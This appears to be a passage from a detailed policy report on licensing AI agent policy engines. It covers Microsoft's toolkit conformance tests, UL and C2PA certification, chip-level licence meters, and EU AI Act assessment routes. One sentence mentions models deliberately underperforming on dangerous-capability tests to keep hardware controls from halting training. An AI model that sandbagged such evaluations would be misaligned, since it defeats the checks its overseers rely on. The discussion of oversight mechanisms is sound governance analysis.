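Suppose the shop loads a single rule that allows every tool call. The engine still intercepts each call before the tool runs. It always returns the same decision, "allow", which is on every version of the list of decisions. It logs each decision and denies an action if its evaluation crashes. No lower-level policy can weaken a ban, because there are no bans. The shop meets all six Baseline requirements even though its agent can email the customer list to anyone.

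The policy engine specification ends with 12 minimum requirements for conformance, none of which concerns what the rules must forbid. An engine that ignored its rules would not conform, because it has to block an action when a matching rule is set to "deny". But the shop's engine applies its rule as written. The published instructions for running the test suite don't ask customers to load their own rules, so the tests could pass without checking those rules.

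The shop doesn't need to write the bad rule, because under the specification the default action "MUST be `allow`" when nobody has loaded a policy. A maker that changed the default to "deny" would have a safer engine but would violate the specification, just as a developer who replaced the suspect points in Dual_EC_DRBG would have failed the official test.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that a developer might add the toolkit to an agent but forget to load the policy files. The dashboard would then show the agent as "governed" even though no rules were in force. Periculo, an outside security team, identified this risk. Microsoft recommends that production systems use a strict mode, in which the engine blocks anything the rules don't explicitly allow. It is also working on a warning for engines that start without a policy.

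The conformance guide nevertheless has a table that matches its levels to legal duties. The table lists Baseline as the minimum level for risk management under Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, on the grounds that the policy engine covers high-risk actions. The shop's engine would reach Baseline without restricting any high-risk actions. The entry for tamper-evident logging is easier to defend because logging is mostly a property of the software, although the gaps in the hash weaken it. The entry for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, comes closest to dealing with the problem because it calls for a policy written for patient information.

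Microsoft calls the table "indicative" and leaves each company's lawyers to decide what is enough. In its list of limitations, it describes the toolkit as enforcement infrastructure, not a "turnkey compliance solution". In *Agent Governance Toolkit*, a Microsoft blog post published soon after the launch, mosiddi (2026) told customers to review and adapt the sample rules before using them in production, and not to treat any built-in rule set as exhaustive. The customer is therefore responsible for choosing adequate rules, as a hospital is for the dose limits in its infusion pumps.

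These warnings are clear, but people can leave them out when they summarise a result. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares the toolkit with the Agentic Trust Framework, a set of requirements from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. It opens by stating that it is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit. It reports that the toolkit fully met 18 of the 25 requirements and partly met seven, though its individual entries add up to 19 and six. The conformance guide still calls this a self-assessment but shortens the result to "25/25 requirements". A buyer who read only that line would not learn that the toolkit met some requirements only partly.

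### Testing the customer's rules

The same tools could test a rule set as well as an engine. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* includes an example that pairs named snapshots with the verdicts a policy should return. A licensor could write such pairs for the hazards it cares about and use them to test the shop's own rules.

For the email agent, the first snapshot might contain a message to a Gmail address, the second a blind copy to an outsider, and the third an address at EXAMPLE.NET in capitals. The expected verdict for each is "deny". Both the tutorial's rule and the rule that allows everything would fail all three. The shop could fix the problem by allowing only recipients at its own domain and checking every recipient field.

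A licence could then require the engine to pass a test suite like Microsoft's whenever its code changed, and the rule set to pass the hazard tests whenever the shop edited it. The toolkit already has a command, `agt audit`, that shows which policies are loaded and detects permissive defaults. Running it every time the agent starts would catch cases where a developer forgot to load the policy files.

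Tests are harder to write for actions that are harmful only in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and to post messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent could read the customer list and then post it in a public channel. The engine would approve each step, so testing either one alone would reveal no problem. The licensor would need a snapshot in which the agent has already read the list and is about to post, along with a rule that takes the earlier step into account. It would also need to check separately that the shop's host records what the agent has read, because the test's snapshot would already include that information.

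## Certificates and keys that can be withdrawn: UL, C2PA and licensed chips

A company that falsely claims to pass Microsoft's conformance tests risks little more than its place on a public list. Other organisations can withdraw something more valuable. UL Solutions, a product-testing company, can withdraw a safety certificate and the right to display its mark. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, controls which products can add signatures to photographs that other programs trust by default. Researchers have also designed AI chips that would stop or slow down when a licence expired. This would be more disruptive than losing a UL certificate, because a company can usually keep selling a product without the certificate, but a data centre can't serve anyone if its chips stop.

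### What UL certifies

UL published its requirements, called UL 3115, on 31 October 2025 and announced the certification service three days later (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 is an "Outline of Investigation", UL's term for criteria it develops itself when a new technology has no established UL standard. Robert Slone, UL's chief scientist, says in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026) that the company can update an outline quickly, which helps in a field that changes as fast as AI. But with an outline, one company writes the requirements, judges products against them and sells the certificate.

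UL Solutions' *UL 3115 AI Safety Certification Services for AI-Enabled Products* divides the requirements into three groups. Technical requirements include robustness and risk management, ethical requirements cover bias and privacy, and governance requirements cover data, documentation and how the maker manages the product over its life. Evaluators may also check whether users can override the product. The service covers customer service applications built on language models, so the online shop could apply for a certificate for its email agent.

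UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates in March. Both went to products that help run buildings and data centres, and neither product is a policy engine for AI agents. One, an energy management system from Qcells, forecasts power supply and demand for data centres. The other, Omniconn Platform 4.0, monitors and controls equipment such as cooling systems in large buildings.

UL's accounts of its method differ. Slone said in May 2026 that UL was working "entirely through document review", with no physical testing, but he also said it tests how a system responds under different conditions. UL Solutions' *Advancing Trust in AI-Enabled Smart Building Operations*, a case study of Omniconn, mentions "targeted technical examination". These accounts might be compatible if UL examined code or watched demonstrations, both of which its terms allow. But a buyer shouldn't assume that UL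 ran its own tests on a certified product the way a laboratory tests a cryptographic module.

A review of documents can still improve how a company works. In UL's promotional case study, Omniconn says the evaluation made it write down who is responsible for decisions about AI risk and how it tells operators about the AI's limitations. The case study has no measurements of whether the platform became safer.

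### How a UL certificate ends

Under UL Solutions' *Service Terms* (2026), a certificate lasts three years if the maker keeps to the terms and passes an annual surveillance audit, for which UL charges separately. The audit checks whether the maker has adequate processes to ensure the product keeps meeting the requirements. UL may also inspect the maker's premises without notice. If the maker learns that its product could be a substantial hazard to users, it must tell UL promptly.

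The strictest term requires the maker to notify UL of every change to the product, and of other changes that might affect conformity, such as a new owner. UL then decides whether the product needs another assessment. If the maker fails to report a change to the product, the certificate is no longer valid, and the terms give the maker no time to correct the mistake.

Suppose the shop had a certificate for its whole email agent, including the rules. The employee who allowed small attachments would have had to report the edit to UL. If the employee forgot, the shop would lose its certificate, perhaps without anyone noticing until the next audit. The same would happen if a programmer fixed a security flaw overnight and didn't tell UL. The terms have no equivalent of the FDA's change control plans, which approve certain changes in advance.

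Reporting every change is manageable for a circuit breaker, whose design may stay the same for years. It is much harder for AI software because, as UL points out, AI products increasingly learn and update themselves over wireless connections. The engine's vendor could avoid some of this reporting by certifying only the engine. The shop could then edit its rules freely, but the certificate would not cover the rules or the agent, because UL's certificates don't extend to a larger product that contains the certified one.

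A maker can also lose its certificate without doing anything wrong. Either side can end the order with 30 days' notice, and UL withdraws the certificate if its services end for any reason. If UL revises its requirements, it sets the date by which the maker must stop using the old certificate.

A maker with a certificate needs separate written permission from UL to use the UL mark, and UL can revoke that permission. A maker that loses it must remove the mark from its products and stop referring to the certification. Even while the permission lasts, advertisements may not imply that UL is "in any way endorsing or certifying the Product", although UL's own press release announced the products' certification.

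UL limits its liability to the fees and expenses that the customer paid for the service, however large the customer's loss. UL therefore has little to lose financially from one bad certificate, and its main incentive to be careful is its reputation. It also sells advice on AI alongside certification. UL Solutions refuses to advise certain medical device customers to protect its impartiality, but its AI service terms contain no such rule.

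A maker that loses its certificate mainly loses a way to reassure customers, unless a large customer or a law requires the certificate. The EU's AI Act requires one for some products.

### How a camera gets a trusted signature

C2PA's standard, called Content Credentials, lets a camera, an editing program or an AI image generator attach a signed record to a file. The record might show that a camera took the picture and that someone later edited it. It also contains a hash of the picture, which will no longer match if the picture is altered afterwards.

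Anyone can build software from a published specification, and C2PA had no control over how people used this one. Scott Perry, who helped to design the conformance programme, described this problem in a talk summarised in Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025). C2PA opened the programme in June 2025. Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains what companies have to do. For a phone maker with a camera app, the process works roughly like this:

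1. The company applies and describes the app's security, including how it creates and stores its keys.
2. The programme's staff review this evidence and ask about anything unclear.
3. The company signs a legal agreement, and C2PA adds the app to a public list of conforming products.
4. A certificate authority, which is an organisation that issues digital certificates, gives the app one for signing pictures.
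5. When someone later opens a picture, their software checks whether the signing certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trust list.

Any certificate authority that meets C2PA's published policy can join the trust list, according to C2PA (2025). A product's signing certificate records one of two assurance levels. The higher level gives more confidence that the signed record reflects how the product is meant to behave. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, but an individual phone may receive a certificate with a lower one.

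Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. One of the three co-chairs of the task force behind the programme works for Google. Companies that compete with C2PA's members might therefore want someone independent to review its decisions, although this connection is not evidence of favouritism.

### What happens to unapproved software

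A camera app that C2PA rejects can still take pictures and sign them with a certificate from elsewhere, and the signature can be mathematically correct. But software that follows C2PA's rules won't trust the signature by default, because the certificate doesn't lead back to the trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* lists products whether or not they have passed, and puts a tick beside those that have.

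C2PA therefore depends on the software that checks pictures, which must recognise the official trust list. C2PA also lets organisations add other authorities for their own purposes. For example, a newspaper could trust pictures from its own unapproved app, but its readers' software would not.

An email service could check for a licensed policy engine's signature in the same way. The shop could still run an unapproved engine, but its agent's emails wouldn't arrive. The licensor would first have to persuade email services to check.

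Few pictures carry Content Credentials so far. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, found them in 15 of the 6,845 images it checked, and 13 of those were valid (IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*). Some pictures probably lose their credentials when they are posted online. In Digimarc's 2026 webinar *Beyond the spec*, the company's technology chief said that X and other social networks strip them from files. Digimarc has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells watermarks that help recover the credentials. While signed pictures are this rare, an app without a trusted certificate is at little disadvantage.

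Revoking a certificate also has little effect on pictures that the app has already signed. An independent service can add a time-stamp to show that the certificate was valid when the app signed the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that the signature then remains valid even if the certificate later expires or an authority revokes it. This protects honest photographers, whose old pictures would otherwise lose their credentials. But if a thief steals an app's key in March and the authority revokes the certificate in June, fakes that the thief signed and time-stamped in April could still pass verification.

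C2PA is also gradually replacing its interim trust list. In the Digimarc webinar, Dom Guinard of SSL.com, a certificate authority, said that certificates under that list were fairly easy to get and that critics complained people could pretend to be a particular tool. C2PA stopped adding to the list on 1 January 2026, but certificates already on it remain valid until they expire. Checking software is supposed to distinguish pictures signed under the old list from those signed under the new one.

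### How much C2PA checks

Perry said in May 2025 that the programme would begin with companies attesting to their own conformance. C2PA had no mechanism yet for holding companies to the specification, but it planned to add independent checks and higher assurance levels later. Applicants do have to supply evidence and answer questions. But C2PA tells the public that conforming products "meet stringent technical and security requirements", which a reader could easily take to mean that an independent laboratory had tested them.

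In February 2026, C2PA (2026) reported that more than 6,000 members and affiliates had live applications of Content Credentials. That figure counts organisations using the standard, not conforming products. C2PA publishes a searchable list of those products, but the announcement does not include a total.

Other critics worry more about what the records reveal. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon (2025) point out that the records can include the exact location where a picture was taken and details about who took it. C2PA's rules let people remove some sensitive information, but a product might not follow that guidance. A picture without a record can also seem less trustworthy, which could hurt a photographer who needs to stay anonymous. Kaye and Dixon did not review the conformance programme, so their criticism concerns the standard itself.

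A trusted signature also doesn't make a picture truthful, because a conforming camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene.

### Putting the licence in a chip

A chip could enforce a licence directly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme in which an AI chip works at full capacity only if it has a valid licence, a small signed file that permits a certain amount of computing. A meter in the chip tracks how much has been used, and when none is left, the chip stops or slows down until its operator installs another licence.

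The meter could count clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. Suppose a chip ticks 1.5 billion times a second and its licence allows 3.9 quadrillion ticks. If the chip runs continuously, the licence lasts about 30 days. Before accepting the next one, the chip makes three checks:

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The signature matches the licensor's public key, which the chip stores | Forging a licence |
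| The licence names this particular chip | Using one licence on many chips |
| The licence number is higher than the last one used | Using the same licence twice |

The chip can do all this without an internet connection, so the licensor has no obvious way to cancel an allowance it has already issued and can only refuse the next one. Smaller allowances would give the licensor faster control, but operators would have to renew more often, perhaps for hundreds of thousands of chips. An operator might also tamper with the meter or the part that slows the chip down, rather than the licence.

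Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more flexible version. A second processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor could enforce rules, such as requiring an unexpired licence for very large computations or halting training if a model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys. The second processor might also need an update every three months or so, and would block the AI chip if it didn't get one.

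Such a device could enforce a term like NVIDIA's guardrail clause, which depended on users to obey it. A developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only on chips with the required safeguards in place and stopped working if a user removed them. This would not work for a model whose unencrypted weights people had already downloaded. The shop would still need its policy engine to check what each email reveals.

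### What exists already

Some of the components are already in use. Intel sells licences through its On Demand programme that unlock extra features in its chips, and many personal computers use Secure Boot, which checks the signature on basic software before running it. Some AI chips can encrypt the data they are working on, although as of April 2025 this did not yet cover work shared between several chips. None of these products makes AI computing depend on a safety test.

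The complete systems are still designs. O'Gara and colleagues call research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent". Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of their proposal is feasible, but expect that early versions may be less secure and support only simpler rules. They also point out that developers could train a model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that the chip would allow training to continue. Detecting this without exposing private details of the training would be very difficult.

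### Who controls the off-switch

The main objection is that the licensor could remotely shut down a company, or another country's data centres, by withholding the next licence. Chips could also stop if the licensor went bankrupt or hackers disabled its servers. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such controls could also help governments increase surveillance and suppress legitimate activities.

Petrie and colleagues try to limit this power. The design would be open for anyone to inspect, and no one could trigger the response to tampering remotely. They also consider always allowing some kinds of work on the chip. The chip's owner, a group of states, or someone in between could control the rules.

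Sharing control helps only if the voting rule is right. Suppose five states issue chip licences together. If each licence needs all five signatures, any one state can shut down a rival's chips by refusing to sign. Requiring only three signatures prevents this, because the other four states can still sign, but it also lets three states keep issuing licences to a developer that the other two consider dangerous.

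### A proposed certificate for each deployment

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a machine-readable certificate showing whether an AI system may operate in a particular place and for a particular purpose. Saparning calls the proposal a "blueprint" and reports no trial. The scheme, the AI Deployment Authorisation Score (ADAS), would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals and rules, effects on third parties, human control, and how easily someone could audit it. A deployment would normally have to meet a minimum on all five, so excellent records could not make up for a missing shutdown mechanism.

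An approved deployment would receive a signed certificate with an expiry date, any conditions, and a hash of the supporting evidence. An authority could revoke it if there was a serious incident, the evidence turned out to be wrong, the system changed too much, or regulators raised the minimum scores. Saparning expects insurers to be the main enforcers, because a hospital might be unable to insure an uncertified AI system.

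The scoring rule needs revising before a computer could apply it. The paper defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm, so a higher score should mean more danger. But its formula approves a system only if the score is at or above the minimum. Taken literally, a minimum of 70 could let a very dangerous system scoring 95 pass and would fail a safe one scoring 5. Saparning probably intends higher scores to mean safer systems, since he writes elsewhere of a risk score getting worse by falling below the threshold.

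He also overstates what the hash can do. It would show that someone had altered an audit report after the assessment, but a report that was false from the start would still have a valid hash. He presents "regulatory lock-in" and "economic rents" as advantages for whoever runs the scheme, but after the Android cases, a competition regulator might see them as reasons to object.

### What the holder loses, and who can appeal

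| What the issuer withdraws | What the holder loses | How quickly | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL certificate and mark | The right to advertise the certification | At once for an unreported change, or after 30 days if UL ends the order | None in the service terms, though a separate general agreement also applies |
| C2PA signing certificate | Default trust in new signatures | When checking software recognises the revocation, or when the certificate expires | Mediation and dispute resolution under the legal agreement |
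| Metered chip licence (design) | Some or all of the chip's computing power | When the current allowance runs out | Not yet designed |
| Update to a chip's rule set (design) | Use of the chip | At the next required update, perhaps within three months | Depends on who controls the rules |
| ADAS certificate (proposal) | Legal permission and possibly insurance | When the authority publishes the revocation | None described |

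The chip designs could do the most damage to a licence holder, but they give the holder no settled way to challenge a decision. Decisions take effect more slowly than at UL, which helps a little because an operator with three weeks of computing left could ask a court or an independent panel to order a new licence. A maker that forgot to report a change to UL has already lost its certificate. But the delay would also give a dangerous developer three more weeks of computing.

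A policy engine's licensor could avoid some of this conflict by refusing to sign new rule sets while leaving the last approved one in force. The shop could then keep answering customers during an appeal, but it couldn't loosen its rules. If the approved rules were themselves the problem, as with the five-megabyte limit that let a customer list through, the licensor would need to block attachments immediately and hear the appeal afterwards.

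Appeals also tend to leave out people who depend on the holder. C2PA's dispute process is for companies that sign its agreement, so a news photographer whose camera maker has lost its certificate can't use it. A hospital that rents computing power would be in a similar position if the data centre's chips lost their licence.

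## The EU AI Act: certificates for AI safety components

UL's certificate is voluntary, but European law requires an independent assessment before some products can be sold. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, which includes some software that protects people from physical harm. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to narrow the definition of a safety component, postpone the high-risk rules and move most of the rules for machinery into a separate law. A learning monitor that stops a factory robot may still need an outside assessor under that law, but the online shop's policy engine probably won't need one under either law.

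### When software counts as a safety component

The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software used only for convenience, efficiency or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, a program that plans a robot arm's movements to save electricity is not a safety component if a bad plan only wastes power, but it could be one if a bad plan might swing the arm into a worker.

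The maker determines the intended purpose. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amends the AI Act, states that the old definition was unclear and risked classing too many systems as high-risk.

A safety component is high-risk if it belongs to a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in the Act, such as those on medical devices, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. An assessment required only because of radio interference doesn't count. The Act also has a separate list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in critical infrastructure, such as transport, as an example.

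The shop's policy engine protects customer data, and a leaked customer list doesn't normally endanger anyone's health or property. The engine isn't part of a listed product either. It may not be an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs, and the engine applies rules that people wrote. This is uncertain, because the Act's categories for assessors include rule-based expert systems. If the vendor sold the same engine to keep a surgical robot's arm within safe limits, the vendor would have to reconsider whether the engine is a safety component under the Act.

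### From requirements to a CE mark

The provider, usually the company that sells the system under its own name, must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of its data, and keep technical documentation and records. It must also test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, but the Act does not specify the figures.

Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once a standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). If the standards bodies don't produce the requested standards, the Commission can write "common specifications" with the same effect.

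The next step is the conformity assessment. For some systems this involves a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved to assess conformity.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition | The provider may do it alone if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body must take part |
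| Other listed uses, including critical infrastructure | The provider alone |
| Safety components of listed products, such as medical devices | The provider or a notified body, depending on the law for that product |

A company can therefore assess its own AI safety component for road traffic, although a failure could kill people. The Commission has the power to require assessment by a notified body for such uses later.

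The 2026 amendments clarify that adding high-risk AI to a listed product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer may do this only if it has also followed standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, it has to use a notified body.

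Notified bodies may not sell advice on high-risk AI systems, a restriction missing from UL's terms for its AI service. They must also carry liability insurance unless the state accepts liability.

Finally, the provider signs a declaration of conformity, which makes the provider responsible for compliance, and adds the CE mark. Software can carry a digital mark. If a notified body was responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark, so a buyer can tell an outside assessment from the provider's own.

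### Expiry, suspension and changes

A notified body's certificate lasts up to five years for AI in listed products and up to four for the separately listed uses. The notified body can extend it after a reassessment.

If a system stops meeting the requirements, the notified body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline the body sets. The body must act proportionately and give reasons, and the provider must be able to appeal. A flexible deadline suits safety software better than the 15 days in the shop's licence, because the body can demand an immediate fix for a dangerous fault and allow longer for missing paperwork.

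If a notified body closes, the Act allows its certificates to remain valid for nine months, provided that another body agrees in writing to take responsibility. The new body must complete a full assessment before it issues new certificates. A licensor of policy engines could make a similar arrangement so that its bankruptcy wouldn't leave every customer without a licence.

A provider needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The rule applies even if the modified system stays with its current user.

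A provider can agree some changes in advance, as with the FDA's change plans. If a system keeps learning after its release, changes the provider described in the original technical documentation don't count as substantial.

### A monitor for an industrial robot

Suppose a company sells a camera-based monitor for factory robots. A trained model detects people in the images, and the monitor stops the robot when someone comes within two metres of the area its arm can reach.

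*The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the route to market for such a product before the July amendments. A notified body would have assessed it under the EU's Machinery Regulation, with further checks under the AI Act. The amendments moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few articles apply directly. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer no longer needs separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. The Act's limits on certificates, described above, also no longer apply directly to the monitor.

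The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, has its own assessment routes:

| Type of monitor | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Learning monitor sold separately | A notified body must take part |
| Learning monitor built into a machine | A notified body must take part, but only for the monitor |
| Ordinary device that detects people | The manufacturer may do it alone if harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the relevant requirements and it has followed them; otherwise a notified body must take part |

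The notified body can examine a sample monitor and its documents, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system, or check an individual unit. If the body examines a sample, the manufacturer must ensure that every monitor it produces matches that sample.

The Machinery Regulation refers to "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", but it is unclear which monitors this covers. Locherer and colleagues point out that the phrase could mean any model produced by training, or only one that keeps changing after release. If it means only the second, a company that freezes its model before sale might be able to treat the monitor as an ordinary detector and assess it without a third party. The monitor might then also avoid the AI requirements that the Commission has to add to the regulation, because those will apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk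 only if its product needs a third-party assessment. Under this reading, the level of scrutiny would depend on when the model learned rather than how well it works, even though a frozen model can still miss people.

### What the robot monitor's maker has to show

A licence for a policy engine could include several requirements from the Machinery Regulation. If part of a protective device is missing or fails, the machine must stop or remain off, which is a legal duty to fail closed. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The machine must be able to identify its installed safety software and must collect evidence when someone changes it.

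Logs of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must cover five years. For machines that evolve, the manufacturer must also make it possible to record data about the safety system's decisions and keep it for a year. The regulation requires these records only so that the manufacturer can show a national authority that its machine conforms. A private licensor would have to write a right of access to them into the licence.

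The technical file contains the risk assessment, the methods used to meet the requirements, and test results. For a safety control based on data, it also describes what the system can do and its limits. Locherer and colleagues doubt that traditional tests will provide enough evidence. For example, an assessor might check whether a sensor detects a black cylinder, but a trained model could learn to recognise the standard test objects without becoming reliable at finding people. The paper suggests that assessors could create their own representative test data and keep it secret from developers.

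It also recommends an assurance argument, which breaks a broad safety claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For the robot, the broad claim might be that the arm never hits anyone. One smaller claim could be that the monitor never misses a person in more than five pictures in a row.

The maker can then work out whether that is good enough. If the camera takes 20 pictures a second, five misses last a quarter of a second. If the robot needs another half-second to stop, a worker approaching at 1.6 metres a second covers 1.2 metres in the total three-quarters of a second, and the arm stops while the worker is still 0.8 metres outside its reach. But someone running at 4 metres a second would cover 3 metres, and the arm could hit them. The assessor therefore has to question the assumed walking speed as well as the model's accuracy, just as someone needed to question Boeing's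 assumptions about pilots.

After the sale, the maker would keep checking the claim about missed pictures and investigate if the claim failed. Locherer and colleagues call such a check a safety performance indicator. The monitor can't reliably count its own misses, so the factory would need a second source, such as a laser scanner, to show that a person was there.

Neither law mentions assurance arguments, and the paper reports no trial of one with a notified body. Two of its four authors work for ifm electronic, which may have a commercial interest in easier approval. The paper acknowledges that smaller companies might struggle to pay for the tools and staff, and that customers might not want a supplier monitoring their machines.

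### Dates, standards and assessors

The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Most of the relevant rules start later, and IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* gives the dates for machinery.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the old Machinery Directive |
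| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements begin for the separately listed high-risk uses |
| 2 August 2028 | They begin for AI in listed products; the new AI requirements for machinery must also apply by this date |

For up to 18 months before the new AI requirements apply, a notified body could therefore assess the robot monitor under the Machinery Regulation. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data and monitoring after sale.

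The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because the standards, common specifications and national authorities were not ready. Locherer and colleagues also report that this kind of approval lacks harmonised standards. Once AI Act standards are available, machine makers may rely on them until the machinery law has its own.

The delay also gives companies a reason to sell early. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the rules begin, it can keep selling that type and model afterwards without complying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A company could avoid certification for years by keeping an old design, even when a redesign would make the system safer.

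The supply of assessors is also uncertain. Organisations already approved under the laws for listed products may assess high-risk AI in those products for now, but must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. For biometric systems, Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that neither the British Standards Institution (BSI) nor DEKRA had announced a designation by October 2026. The Dutch accreditation body accredited DEKRA for this work in March, but accreditation alone doesn't make a company a notified body.

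BSI launched three services that month to sell in the meantime. The first is a pilot that takes biometric systems through the Act's assessment procedure. It can only help providers prepare, because BSI can't issue the formal certificate until it is designated.

The second service tests finished applications built on language models, including their prompts, data and guardrails. The shop could buy this independent evaluation for its email agent. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant or toxic. These measures might not reveal that the agent can email a customer list to an outsider, so the shop would need to ask for that test separately.

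The third service assesses how a company manages the risks of a particular AI product. A company that passes gets a certificate and can use BSI's Mark of Trust, but neither replaces a legally required assessment. A buyer who sees "BSI" on a product would have to check which service its maker bought.

### Certification as a defence in court

Some US proposals would reward certification with protection from lawsuits instead of making it a condition of sale. California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is an example. Under an early version of the bill, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could use the certificate as a defence.

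This would give companies a reason to seek a certificate even if customers didn't ask for one. Losing the certificate would also harm a company, unlike losing a place on Microsoft's public list of conforming products. Private verifiers might update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law, and they could specialise in particular kinds of AI.

The main objection is that injured people would bear the losses from a verifier's mistakes. Suppose a certified chatbot gives a customer dangerous instructions for repairing a heater, and the customer's house burns down. If the certificate defeats the customer's claim, they lose compensation a court might otherwise have awarded, even though they had no say in choosing the verifier or its tests. Developers would also have an incentive to choose the most lenient verifier, and verifiers that depend on their fees would have an incentive to be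 lenient.

Under a weaker form of protection, the certificate would count as evidence that the developer took reasonable care, but the injured person could still prove otherwise. For a policy engine, the protection could also apply only if the customer runs the certified version with the approved rules. Otherwise a vendor could help a customer loosen strict rules and still rely on the certificate issued for them.

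## What a passed conformance test can establish

If a certificate can protect a developer in court, the judge needs to know what the test behind it proved. A pass directly proves only that the product gave the required answers to the test cases. Buyers and regulators want to infer that the product will also stop forbidden actions in daily use. How far that inference holds depends on the kind of rule, how the test cases were chosen, and whether the product behaves the same way outside testing.

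### Rules that a gate can enforce

Some rules can't be enforced perfectly, however well a company builds its engine. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) studies gates. These are programs, like the shop's policy engine, that must allow or block each action before it happens and can't undo it afterwards. A perfect gate would block every violation and never interfere with an agent that keeps to the rules. Ray proves that such a gate is possible only if every violation of the rule shows at a definite step and the gate has the kind of memory needed to recognise that step.

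A daily payment cap meets this condition. Suppose the shop's agent may pay each supplier up to $1,000 a day and has already paid one of them $900. Another $80 is within the cap, but a further $50 would violate it by bringing the total to $1,030, and the gate can block that payment.

The rule "every payment is eventually confirmed" does not meet the condition. If the agent pays on Monday and the supplier has not confirmed by Friday, nobody has broken the rule yet, because the confirmation could still come on Saturday. The same is true on every later day, so a violation never becomes certain. The gate can't block the payment at the start either, because that would stop payments that suppliers were going to confirm. With a two-day deadline, a violation would become certain when the deadline passed, but the money would already be gone. The shop would have to require the agent to get a confirmation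 before it pays.

A tester could still write a conformance test for the original rule, in which a payment goes out and a confirmation follows. Any engine that allows payments would pass.

There are also limits on what a program can determine from a rule set. A licensor might want to check automatically whether a rule set ever forbids anything, which would catch a shop that loads only a rule allowing everything. Ray shows that for some rule languages no program can always answer this question. Two counters that rules can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to create the problem, because they can imitate any computer program. Someone could therefore write a rule set that blocks an action only if a certain program eventually stops running. A checker that could always determine whether such a rule set ever blocks the action could also determine whether any program eventually stops,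 which no general method can do. The same obstacle prevents a complete search for rules that can never take effect, a fault that AWS's tool looks for in Cedar.

A licensor can avoid the problem by restricting the language. If counters only go up, stay separate for each supplier, and are compared only with fixed numbers, a program can always find the answer. For the $1,000 cap, the program can treat all totals above $1,000 as the same. It can also follow just one supplier, because one supplier's total doesn't affect another's. A new counter starts each day, so no counter has to go down, but the engine then needs a trusted clock. The restricted language can still express payment caps, rate limits and a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws access. The check would detect a rule set that forbids nothing, but it wouldn't detect one that forbids the wrong things.

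### Rules that need judgement

Enforcing a payment cap takes only arithmetic. But if the shop forbids its agent to email personal data to outsiders, a trained classifier or a language model, which Ray calls a judge, usually decides whether a text contains personal data. The judge gives each email a risk score, and the engine blocks emails that score at or above a threshold.

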